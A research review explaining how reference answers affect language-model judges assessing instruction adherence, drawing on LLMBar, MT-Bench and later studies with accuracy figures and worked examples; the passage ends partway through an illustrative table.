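# Reference Answers in AI Judging of Instruction Adherence

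## How a reference answer enters an AI judge's decision

An AI judge is a language model prompted to assess other language models' responses. It reads an instruction and one or more responses, then gives a score or names the better response. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to label training data, mostly because people are slower and more expensive.

A reference is an answer to the same instruction, given to the judge as an aid. It works somewhat like a teacher's marking key, except that many instructions have no single right answer and the reference itself may be wrong. The judge is assessing instruction adherence, meaning how far a response does what the instruction asks, no more and no less. A reference may keep the judge's attention on the task, but it may also bias the verdict toward the reference's own mistakes, length or style.

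*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of AI judges and set out two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one response and assigns a number. Pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Grading scales better, but it can miss small differences, and scores may shift if the judge model changes. Weak judges also tend to give both responses the same score. ChatGPT did so on 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the test set and the prompt, when Zeng, Yu and colleagues asked it to score the two responses separately. For the stronger GPT-4, the choice of format made no significant difference. Most research on reference answers uses pairwise comparison.

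Scoring text against a reference is much older than AI judging. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, and *ROUGE* (2004), a set of measures for summaries, both count the words and word sequences that a machine's text shares with a reference, which for ROUGE is an ideal summary written by a person. Counting is repeatable and takes little compute, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) makes the usual criticism that overlap often misses coherence, factual accuracy and relevance. Chatbots made the problem worse. Most of the questions that Zheng and colleagues wanted to ask were open-ended and had no reference answer, and a request for a travel blog post has countless good replies that share few words. A judge that needed only the instruction and the responses avoided both difficulties, so reference-free judging became the norm. Overlap still has uses, however.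 *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU against a reference as a training reward for instruction following, and the resulting model scored 66.7 on creative tasks, compared with 67.2 for a model trained with a learned reward model.

### Adherence is not polish

Consider the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4". One response is "96", which completes the task, since 6 × 4² = 96. The other explains in two fluent sentences how to find the surface area of a cube and ends with the general formula, 6s², but never calculates anything. Its explanation is also muddled, because it describes multiplying the side by itself twice, which would give the volume. A judge that rewards explanation will still rate it highly. It is an off-instruction response, one that departs from the instruction while looking more polished or detailed than the response that obeys.

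The pair comes from LLMBar, a test set for judges built around this kind of mismatch and introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In another LLMBar pair, the question is what happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia. The correct response is one short sentence saying that there was an independence referendum. The other response is a paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement that leaves out the referendum.

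Length alone can sway an AI judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. A list of five items thus became a list of ten that repeated every point. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%. These models date from 2023, and the size of the effect clearly depends on the judge. Whatever the judge, adherence is separate from appearance, because a response can be long, well formatted and accurate in every sentence and still answer a different question.

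### The procedure

In the simplest version of the procedure, the judge model first writes the reference itself, in a separate call that contains the instruction but neither response. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when asked on its own, yet misjudged other models' answers to the same problem. Telling the judge to work out its own solution first, inside the judging prompt, helped only partly, because the judge often copied mistakes from the answers it was judging. So they had the judge answer beforehand and then showed it that answer as a reference. In the cube example, a model that can do the calculation writes something like "96". Zeng and colleagues also asked for a concise reply at this stage, which makes a long explanation of formulas less likely.

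The reference then goes into the judging prompt under its own heading, along with the instruction and the two responses. The responses have neutral labels such as "Output (a)" and "Output (b)". Zeng and colleagues used the heading "A reference output generated by a strong AI assistant", even when the judge itself had generated the reference.

The prompt should also state what the reference is for, and practice varies a lot. Zeng and colleagues gave no explanation beyond the heading, though most of their prompts with a reference also included general rules, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction before helpfulness or detail. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fuller directions in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. In their main prompt, they present the reference as an effective and correct answer and tell the judge to check facts against it, especially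 numbers, consider how closely each response matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. In a second prompt, they make similarity to the reference the only criterion. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses an even stricter prompt for grading one response at a time. A response counts as correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference, and the judge must not use outside knowledge.

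Finally, the judge gives its verdict, and the experimenter runs the same prompt again with the two responses in the opposite order, because judges often favour the response in a particular position regardless of its content. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in only 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Such pairs are a hard test, since people can't always tell them apart either. To combine the two runs, Zheng and colleagues declared a response the winner only if it won in both orders and otherwise called a tie, while Zeng and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, averaged accuracy over the two orders.

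### Different references for one cube

The verdict now depends on what the reference contains. In the cube example, four plausible references do not all move the verdict in the same direction. The analysis below is based on reasoning about the prompts, not on measured results.

Suppose the reference is "96". One response matches it exactly, and the other is a confident explanation about cubes that gives no number. Comparing each with the reference makes it easy to see that the second response lacks the value the instruction required. The explanation also stops looking like a merit, since the reference has none. The judge no longer has to work out the answer while reading the explanation.

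A reference can mislead a judge without containing any factual error. Suppose the reference instead recites the formula, with a sentence or two of explanation and no final figure. It then fails to follow the instruction in the same way as the off-instruction response, so that response matches it closely and "96" looks curt and incomplete. A judge told to prefer the response nearer to the reference is likely to choose wrongly. A judge told to put the instruction first has a better chance of choosing correctly, because the prompt still contains the request for a calculation.

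In practice, I would guess for any chat model, a mixed case is more common, where the reference is a full sentence such as "The surface area of the cube is 96." The old overlap metrics work poorly here. The off-instruction response contains seven of the sentence's eight words, missing only the answer, while the response "96" contains just one. The main reason to give a reference to a language model instead of a word counter is that a judge that reads for meaning can recognize 96 as the deciding word.

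In the last case, the reference is "144", which is wrong but plausible, since a small language model gave this answer when Zeng and colleagues asked it the question. "96" now directly contradicts the reference, and the prompt may require the judge to be strict about numbers. The formula doesn't visibly contradict the reference. To find the conflict, the judge would have to substitute 4 for s and get 96, and it would then have to decide that the reference is wrong. Under the rule in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, which forbids outside knowledge, the correct answer "96" fails. In a pairwise comparison, the vaguer response may win because it gives no figure.

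### Four kinds of reference and their cost

A self-generated reference is one that the judge model writes before it sees or compares the responses. It takes one extra model call per instruction and needs no other model or human labour. Its weakness is that the judge's own mistakes carry over into its verdicts. In the cube example, a judge that arrives at 144 will mark the responses against 144. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) deliberately uses the judge's own answer to tie its verdicts more closely to its ability to do the task.

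A strong-model reference comes from a more capable model than the judge. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write references for eleven weaker judges. For a later training experiment, they generated 60,000 references with DeepSeek-V3 for about $40 in total, less than a tenth of a cent each. This method requires a model better than the judge, which leaves open what to do for the best judge available. The references also carry over the stronger model's tendencies, including long explanations.

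Human-written references, including model answers that a person has corrected, are the expensive kind. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on them, took instructions and answers for eight types of task from an existing collection called No Robots, but its team had to hire experts to write both for three types that involve scientific text. Even choosing the better of two responses, a cheaper job in the same project, cost roughly 80 cents each time, because annotators earned $16 an hour and spent about three minutes on each choice. That is about the cost of 1,200 of the DeepSeek references, and writing a good answer from scratch presumably takes longer than picking one.

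A response-adapted reference is a revised version of the response being judged. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for tasks with many good answers, where a judge using a fixed reference can penalise a response merely for being different. To judge a pair, the method picks one response at random and has a model revise it to fit the instruction better. The model also sees the other response as guidance, with a warning that it may be imperfect. In the cube example, the reference could depend on which response is picked. "96" needs no revision, while the formula might be revised into a paragraph with 96 at the end.

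Zhang and colleagues count two model calls per judgment with an adapted reference, one to revise and one to evaluate. A self-generated reference also takes two calls for a single judgment, but it can be reused when several responses answer the same instruction. In their training work, Shi and colleagues compared five responses to each instruction in every possible pairing, for a total of ten comparisons. Adapted references would require ten revisions for these comparisons, while a single ordinary reference is enough for all of them.

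### How LLMBar is built

Testing whether a reference answer helps an AI judge requires pairs in which one response is definitely better, which ordinary preference data often doesn't provide. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write a single yes-or-no question, where one response asks about having lunch and the other about attending a meeting. Both responses follow the instruction, but the source data labels one as better. They cite agreement between human annotators of only 66% and 63% on two widely used datasets, and argue that such labels can't show how accurate a judge is.

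LLMBar has 419 pairs, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. The 100 pairs in its Natural set come from existing preference data. The team checked the candidates by hand and dropped or repaired any without an objective winner. One instruction was to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow", which could mean several things. The team changed the request to a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct response, "Covered with snow were the trees".

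The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial set, in which the wrong response tends to look better. It has four subsets, which differ in where that response comes from:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the off-instruction response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar but different instruction from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an altered instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
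| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write something that seems right but does not help |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

For Neighbor, a program searches a dataset for the instruction closest in meaning to the original whose similarity is still below a set threshold. A weak model answers the original instruction and a stronger source answers the neighbouring one, so the off-instruction response tends to be better written. In GPTInst pairs, the wrong response often answers a version of the instruction with one phrase changed, such as explaining "bigger fish to fry" when the instruction asks about "smaller fish to fry". GPTOut pairs were hard to produce because GPT-4's attempts at subtly unhelpful responses were mostly either correct or obviously bad, though one that was kept answers a request for a nickname with "Nickname".

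Four judges based on ChatGPT then voted on each candidate in both orders, and the team discarded it if most of the eight votes were correct. The team checked the remaining candidates by hand. The voting filter deliberately makes the set hard, especially for ChatGPT, so scores on it don't predict how often a judge errs in everyday use. GPTOut may be biased in the other direction, since a GPT-4 judge may have an advantage on responses that GPT-4 wrote.

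The cube example is a Neighbor pair, and it shows why the hand check was necessary. The neighbouring instruction was "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", and the formula is a fair answer to that. LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, answered the original instruction with "144". The researchers noticed this error and changed the answer to 96 only after the pair had passed the filter. The ChatGPT votes that let the pair through are therefore poor evidence that the formula would have beaten the right answer.

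To test the labels, two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data judged a random sample of 80 pairs. They agreed on 75, or 94%: 18 of 20 from the Natural set and 57 of 60 from the Adversarial set. The sample is small and the annotators were colleagues of the curators, but agreement was far higher than the 63% and 66% for the older collections.

### Accuracy and positional agreement

Studies that use LLMBar report accuracy and positional agreement. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, averaged over both orders of the responses; guessing gives 50%. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response when the order is swapped. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders for every pair, so it scores 50% for accuracy and zero for agreement.

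Accuracy and positional agreement together show how many pairs the judge got right in both orders, got wrong in both, or flipped on. A flipped pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half correct. Accuracy therefore equals the share of pairs right in both orders plus half the share that flip, and the share that flip is 100% minus positional agreement. On the 134 Neighbor pairs, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, judging without a reference, had 19.0% accuracy and 87.3% agreement, which means it got 17 pairs right in both orders, flipped on 17 and got 100 wrong both times. Swapping the responses can't correct those 100 verdicts, because the judge preferred the off-instruction response in both positions.

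## Self-written references on pairs where the wrong response looks better

With a few general rules added to the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat judged 86 Neighbor pairs wrong in both orders, down from 100. Adding a self-generated reference as well reduced the number to 67, which is still half of the Neighbor pairs.

These figures come from Zeng and colleagues' original LLMBar experiments, the first controlled test of self-generated references on instruction adherence. They gave each judge the same pairs under different prompts. Every pairwise prompt with a reference also contained the rules, so the fair comparison is between rules alone and rules plus a reference. The main judges were GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's PaLM2 and LLaMA-2. These 2023 models are now far behind the best, so the changes between prompts are more informative than the scores.

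### Small gains and some losses

The table gives accuracy on the Adversarial set in percent, with each of the four subsets counting equally.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | PaLM2 | LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to choose | 73.1 | 60.7 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| Rules | 80.8 | 65.2 | 37.1 | 30.6 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 76.6 | 55.1 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 82.0 | 66.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
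| Rules and self-generated reference | 82.6 | 66.3 | 41.5 | 31.7 |
| Rules, criteria and reference | 82.8 | 69.5 | 43.4 | 38.9 |

Adding the reference to the rules raised accuracy by 1.8 points for GPT-4, 1.1 for PaLM2, 4.4 for LLaMA-2 and 1.1 for ChatGPT. Falcon-180B-Chat fell from 51.4% to 51.0%, but it chose responses by their position so often that its score means little. LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT stayed well below the 50% that guessing would give, in ChatGPT's case partly because the researchers had used it to filter the pairs.

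GPT-4 judged each of the 319 pairs in both orders, and the published percentages imply that it got 517 of the 638 verdicts right with the rules and 528 with the reference. That gain of 11 verdicts could easily be noise. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) later ran the same version of GPT-4 with nearly the same rules prompt and got 79.3%. This is 1.5 points below the original result, a difference almost as large as the gain from adding a reference.

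ChatGPT's small average gain combines larger gains and losses on individual subsets. Its accuracy fell from 41.5% to 37.2% on GPTOut and from 34.8% to 29.3% on Manual, but those subsets hold 47 and 46 pairs, so the losses amount to four and five verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 28.0% on the 134 Neighbor pairs, a gain of 23 verdicts, and it gained another ten verdicts on the 92 GPTInst pairs. If every pair counted equally, ChatGPT's gain would be 3.8 points instead of 1.1.

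None of the four main judges lost accuracy on Neighbor or GPTInst. In those subsets the wrong response usually answers a different instruction, and an answer to the actual instruction makes the mismatch easier to see. GPT-4 wrote the wrong responses in GPTOut as subtly unhelpful attempts at the right task, so a weak judge's own answer may offer less contrast there. The pattern isn't firm, though, since PaLM2 got five more verdicts right on GPTOut and five fewer on Manual.

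On the Natural set, the reference had no consistent effect. GPT-4 stayed at 95.5% and ChatGPT at 81.5%, while PaLM2 rose from 83.0% to 85.5% and LLaMA-2 fell from 80.5% to 76.5%.

### Why positional agreement fell

Positional agreement on the Adversarial set fell for all four judges when they had a reference. GPT-4 went from 91.0% to 88.0%, PaLM2 from 72.1% to 70.1%, LLaMA-2 from 72.0% to 62.2% and ChatGPT from 61.3% to 57.7%. Whether this drop is a problem depends on which pairs started to flip, because a judge that goes from being wrong in both orders to being wrong in only one has become less consistent but more accurate.

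The published percentages convert into pair counts for three of the judges. LLaMA-2 is missing because its GPTInst percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs.

| Judge and prompt | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules | 246 | 25 | 48 |
| GPT-4, rules and reference | 246 | 36 | 37 |
| PaLM2, rules | 162 | 95 | 62 |
| PaLM2, rules and reference | 168 | 94 | 57 |
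| ChatGPT, rules | 29 | 114 | 176 |
| ChatGPT, rules and reference | 32 | 132 | 155 |

GPT-4 got the same number of pairs right in both orders with the reference as without it. Its accuracy rose only because a net eleven pairs moved from wrong in both orders to wrong in just one. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a response must win in both orders. Under that rule, the reference would have added no correct winners and turned a net eleven wrong winners into ties. That still helps someone who collects training labels and can discard ties, but it is a smaller benefit than the rise in accuracy suggests.

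### Rules, criteria and reasoning

The rules improved GPT-4's accuracy more than anything else in the table. They added 7.7 points, more than four times what the reference added afterwards, and required no extra model call. Under these rules, faithful execution comes first, and a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The rules account for most of the boost of around ten points that Zeng and colleagues report for GPT-4 from rules, criteria and a reference combined. PaLM2 and LLaMA-2 gained 4.5 points each from the rules, while ChatGPT lost 1.4.

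Self-written criteria are the closest alternative to a reference. The judge reads the instruction and writes up to three questions that a good response should satisfy, then receives them when it compares the pair. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 asked whether the response gave exactly three tips, whether they were relevant and beneficial, and whether it left out everything else. Like a self-generated reference, criteria require one extra call and focus the judge on the task before it sees either response. Because they don't commit the judge to a particular answer, they can't carry an arithmetic error into the verdict.

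Neither the reference nor the criteria was clearly better alone. They scored within a point of each other for GPT-4 and PaLM2, while the reference was 3.2 points ahead for LLaMA-2 and the criteria were 5.6 points ahead for ChatGPT. Judges did best with both. Adding a reference to the criteria raised scores by 0.8 points for GPT-4, 1.6 for ChatGPT, 3.4 for PaLM2 and 5.1 for LLaMA-2, so a reference seems to provide something the criteria lack.

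Step-by-step reasoning, in which the judge writes a short explanation before its verdict, lowered GPT-4's score by 4.2 points and PaLM2's by 10.1, but raised LLaMA-2's and ChatGPT's slightly. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favored the better-looking response even more strongly. A judge that writes its own reference also produces extra text before deciding, so extra writing alone can't explain why the two methods' results differ. However, the judge writes the reference from the instruction alone, whereas it writes the explanation with the attractive wrong response already in view.

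The team also tried two more elaborate methods on GPT-4. A debate between several copies of the judge reached 78.9% accuracy, lower than using the rules alone. Having the judge reconcile its own conflicting verdicts from the two orders raised positional agreement to 96.0% but left accuracy at 80.1%.

### A small judge with GPT-4's answer

Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model built for grading, gained the most from a reference on the Adversarial set. It scores one response at a time from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Zeng and colleagues gave it a rubric about following the instruction honestly, then compared its scores for the two responses in each pair. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% without a reference to 59.7% with one written by GPT-4, and it improved on all four subsets.

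The reference improved Prometheus's choices as well as reducing ties. The share of pairs with different scores increased from 53% to 60%, which could explain part of the rise in accuracy because ties count as half correct. But when the scores differed, Prometheus scored the right response higher about 46% of the time without the reference and about 66% of the time with it.

GPT-4 wrote the references and may have supplied knowledge that Prometheus lacked, so the result is little evidence of what a judge gains from its own answer. Even with these references, Prometheus remained well behind GPT-4 as the judge, which scored 73.1% with just the plain prompt. Someone who can call GPT-4 for a reference could ask it for the verdict instead. Using it for references makes economic sense mainly when one reference can serve many comparisons, or when GPT-4 writes the references once and a cheap judge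 runs repeatedly.

### Arithmetic, word limits and requests for bad answers

Zeng and colleagues also built harder subsets outside the main 419 pairs. One uses addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In one example, the task is to add 75 and 48. In base 9, 5 + 8 is 14 (one nine and four ones), and carrying the 1 gives the correct response's answer of 134. The other response states that it is using base 9 but adds in base 10 and gets 123. A companion subset keeps the same responses but changes the instruction to base 10, which makes the 123 response correct and the 134 response wrong.

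The next table shows accuracy in percent with rules alone, followed by accuracy with rules, criteria and a self-generated reference.

| Subset | GPT-4 | PaLM2 | LLaMA-2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 21.3 → 93.5 | 55.6 → 52.8 | 50.9 → 65.7 | 50.0 → 46.3 |
| Base-10 addition | 63.9 → 94.4 | 46.3 → 92.6 | 49.1 → 48.1 | 50.0 → 71.3 |
| Lexical constraints | 46.6 → 55.6 | 19.1 → 29.2 | 21.3 → 20.2 | 28.1 → 29.2 |
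| Negation | 97.5 → 98.3 | 80.5 → 87.3 | 5.9 → 16.1 | 20.3 → 69.5 |

The experiment can't show whether the reference caused GPT-4's jump from 21.3% to 93.5%, because the researchers tested the criteria and the reference only together on these subsets. There is also reason to doubt that the reference helped, because many of the references presumably had the wrong total. The researchers kept base 9 additions that GPT-4 got wrong with zero, one, two and four worked examples in its prompt but got right with sixteen, and the prompt for writing a reference contains no worked examples.

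The combination could still have worked in at least two ways. The criteria may have told the judge to check that each step used base 9. Or a reference with the wrong total may still have shown base-9 carrying, which would make the correct response look more familiar. Testing each aid on its own would settle how it worked. In base 10, step-by-step reasoning alone brought GPT-4 to 84.3%, so much of the gain there didn't require a reference. In base 9, the same method left it at 22.2%.

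References helped much less on the 89 pairs with lexical constraints. Their instructions set mechanical requirements, such as exactly 23 words or no letter "f", and explicitly allow the response to sacrifice quality to meet them. GPT-4 improved by nine points, but only to 55.6%, and LLaMA-2 got slightly worse. Even with a perfect 23-word reference, the judge still has to count the words in each response. The judge may also fail to meet the constraint when it writes the reference.

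The negation pairs ask for an unhelpful response, which makes the helpful one wrong. With rules alone, LLaMA-2 chose correctly only 5.9% of the time and ChatGPT 20.3%. Both scored 99.2% on the same responses when the instruction asked for a helpful one, so they could tell which response was helpful but had overlooked the unusual request. With both criteria and a reference, ChatGPT's accuracy rose to 69.5%. Writing an answer, or questions about one, may make a judge consider a request it would otherwise overlook. The size of ChatGPT's gain should be treated with some caution because the researchers had again used ChatGPT to select difficult pairs.

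### Short references and a flattering label

Two details of the reference prompts could account for part of the improvement in the main experiment. The first is that Zeng and colleagues told the judge to write concise references. Correct responses in LLMBar are often the shorter ones, as in the cube and Catalonia examples, so a judge that prefers whichever response resembles the reference would pick the right one more often without understanding the instruction any better.

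LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT made their largest gains on Neighbor, at 10.1 and 8.6 points. The wrong responses in that set come from stronger writers than the right ones and are probably longer. The gains therefore fit the length explanation, but they fit the intended explanation equally well, because the wrong responses also answer a different instruction. The paper doesn't give separate lengths for right and wrong responses. The baseline also discourages length somewhat, because its rules discourage unnecessary content. A cleaner test would have the same judge write a short and a long reference for each instruction, then compare the verdicts reached with each.

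The second detail is the "strong AI assistant" heading, which may lead a judge to defer to the reference. Deference helps when the reference is right, but deferring to wrong references may have caused ChatGPT's losses on GPTOut and Manual, though the counts are too small to tell. Zeng and colleagues did not try a neutral heading.

### Twenty-five judges and fifteen prompts

Testing a few judges isn't enough to tell whether a prompt helps in general, so Liu and colleagues tested all 375 combinations of 25 open models, from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 15 judging methods. They used four datasets with human labels, including the two LLMBar sets. The other two were MTBench, which contains 200 comparisons of chatbot conversations, and InstruSum, which has 411 pairs of summaries, usually of long articles, written to a specific requirement. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged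 over the 25 judges.

| Method | LLMBar Adversarial | LLMBar Natural | MTBench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 53.5 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| Criteria | 56.2 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Self-generated reference | 57.5 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Reference from GPT-4o | 58.0 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| Criteria and self-generated reference | 58.3 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
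| Critique of each response first | 61.8 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 63.8 |

This is much better evidence for self-generated references than the original test. Across 25 judges, they raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the Adversarial set, where the response that follows instructions less well is more polished. Criteria added somewhat less. But references lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MTBench, where people had compared conversations, and by 0.8 on InstruSum, where they had compared summaries. All three changes were statistically significant. A good summary can take many forms, which gives a judge more opportunity to penalise a response for differing from its own.

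Who wrote the reference made surprisingly little difference on average. GPT-4o was a far better judge than most of the 25 models, yet its references beat the models' own by only half a point on the Adversarial set. Both kinds of reference appeared under the same "strong AI assistant" heading, so the label can't explain the size of the gap. However, GPT-4o's references avoided significant losses on the other two datasets, which is a reason to prefer them if the cost is acceptable.

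PrePair, the last method in the table, did better on the Adversarial set than any reference. The judge first critiques each response separately, looking for serious flaws, and then compares the two using those critiques. As with a self-written reference, the judge does some work before it sees the responses side by side. PrePair worked especially well for weak judges, while criteria with a reference worked better for stronger ones. On InstruSum, PrePair did worse than every other method in the table.

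Strong judges could still benefit from a reference. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model at the time, had the best result for an open model on the Adversarial set, rising from 83.1% with rules to 87.8% with a GPT-4o reference. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when judging without a reference. The pairing therefore did better than either model judging alone, although the highest score among 375 combinations tends to overstate how well that combination performs.

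The preprint version, *REIFE* (2024), also reports consistency across the two orders, measured with a chance-corrected coefficient. Averaged over judges and datasets, consistency fell from 46.0 with rules to 41.1 with a self-generated reference. The drop was largest on InstruSum, from 32.4 to 24.9, and smaller on the Adversarial set, from 47.3 to 44.5. Accuracy also fell on InstruSum, so the lower consistency there can't be explained simply by judges correcting earlier mistakes in only one of the two orders.

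A popular prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, offers a rough test of when the judge should write its answer. It tells the judge to answer the question first, but in the same call that contains both responses. With this prompt, the 25 open judges averaged 46.2% on the Adversarial set, against 53.5% with the rules prompt, and GPT-4o fell from 84.5% to 78.8%. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that judges copy mistakes from answers they can see. But the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the Arena-Hard prompt also asks about creativity and missing information, which could reward the wrong responses in LLMBar. On MTBench, both GPT-4o and the open judges scored higher with the Arena-Hard prompt than with the rules prompt.

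### Where accuracy stands now

The highest score Liu and colleagues recorded on the Adversarial set was 88.6%, by o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It used the ordinary rules prompt and had no reference. Its score was only about six points below the 95% rate at which the expert annotators agreed with each other on the pairs they checked. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the best judges today very likely score higher.

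Reasoning models also change how the 2023 results should be read. GPT-4 did worse when prompted to explain itself briefly, but that is different from training a model to work through a problem. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges that reason this way with non-reasoning versions, which it gave aids including references, rubrics and worked examples. The aids helped, but the reasoning judges were still more accurate and used computing power more efficiently. A model that reasons at length may well work out its own answer before choosing, in which case a separate self-written reference adds less.

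LLMBar is still used as a benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested thirteen models on LLMBar's Adversarial set and found that their error rates closely tracked the paper's own measures of judge robustness. The paper describes the quality differences between the benchmark's responses as coarse, so a good score on LLMBar doesn't guarantee that a judge can separate two competent answers.

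Small judges still often choose the wrong response. *VERA* (2026) presents a method that periodically updates a judge, and tests it on models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The method raised accuracy on the Adversarial set from 59.63% to 64.95% for the smaller model and from 57.05% to 70.18% for the larger. Both results are below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 when simply asked to choose, so judges of this size have much more room to benefit from a good reference than the best models do.

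## Judging tasks that the judge cannot do itself

A self-generated reference is the judge's own answer, so its value should depend on whether the judge can do the task. LLMBar's labels can't show this directly, because they cover only the two responses, not the judge's answer. Other studies have the same model both answer a question and judge someone else's answer to it, then compare the results item by item.

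### GPT-4's own maths

In a small test, Zheng and colleagues measured how much better GPT-4 judged maths answers when it was given its own answer. GPT-4 judged answers from two weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten questions. It judged each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts, and a verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, six times when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and three times when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had written separately.

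Most of the improvement therefore came from having the judge solve the problem. Moving the solution into a separate call prevented only three more failures, in a test of ten questions that each appeared twice. The count also leaves out cases where the judge rejected a correct answer, so a judge that simply became harsher would have scored well. Still, the test supports the paper's diagnosis that GPT-4 often had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it.

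But GPT-4's own answers were unreliable. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the question set introduced in the same paper. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these answers in *No Free Labels* and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that relies on this reference will mark the correct answer as wrong.

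### How closely answering and judging are linked

*Do Before You Judge* tested the link on a much larger scale, with eleven judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families. The questions came from 21 subtasks: 14 subjects in MMLU Pro (a multiple-choice exam), three sets of maths word problems (including GSM8K) and four sets of chatbot comparisons. The researchers drew 100 questions from each subtask and had three weaker models answer them. Each judge answered the same questions itself and marked each of the weaker models' answers correct or incorrect.

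A judge that accepts almost every answer will score well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, whatever it knows. This makes it misleading to compare a judge's scores on questions it answered correctly with its scores on the rest. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on the first group and 32.7 on the second. (F1 is high when a judge accepts most of the right answers and few wrong ones.) The weaker models usually also get the judge's missed questions wrong, so the second group contains mostly wrong answers. The judges were too ready to accept these answers. On MMLU Pro they marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were.

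To remove this effect, the researchers used a partial correlation. Every item has three yes-or-no values: G, whether the judge answered the question correctly; J, whether its verdict was right; and A, whether the answer it judged was correct. If r with two letters is the ordinary correlation between those two values, the partial correlation between G and J is

(r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

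The subtraction removes the part of the link between G and J that arises only because both vary with A. A result of 0 means that no linear link remains, and 1 means that the remaining link is positive and perfectly linear.

The remaining link was weak. Across eleven judges and three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. When the judges received their own answers as references, 22 of the 33 were above 0.5. The table shows the average over the eleven judges.

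| Dataset | Judge solves the question while judging | Judge also sees its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU Pro | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the question first, so the increase comes from giving the judge an answer it wrote without seeing the response.

The MMLU Pro row is the best evidence here. On GSM8K the strongest judges made very few mistakes, which leaves little to correlate. The MT-Bench row, which looks strongest, has an almost mechanical explanation. In the chatbot sets, an "answer" is a verdict on which of two responses is better, and the judge has to say whether another model's verdict was right. The judge's own answer is therefore its earlier verdict on the same pair. A judge that sticks to that verdict will produce a high correlation, which is little evidence of what happens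 when it writes a full response of its own.

*Do Before You Judge* attributes the weak original link to judges' sensitivity to the responses they are judging. It splits the results four ways, by whether the judge and the weaker model each answered correctly. Judges did best when the weaker model's answer was correct, whether or not they had solved the question themselves. When the judge had solved an MMLU Pro question but the weaker model's answer was wrong, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%. They accepted many wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly in a separate call, much as GPT-4 had in 2023. The split can't show how much of this comes from persuasive wrong reasoning and how much from a general tendency to say "correct". Keeping the final answer fixed while varying the explanation would help separate the two.

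### Correlation can rise while accuracy falls

A stronger link between answering and judging doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts. Suppose a judge handles 100 items with the results below, which are made up for illustration.

| | Unaided verdict right | Unaided verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answer right** | 60 | 15 |
| **Own answer wrong** | 10 | 15 |

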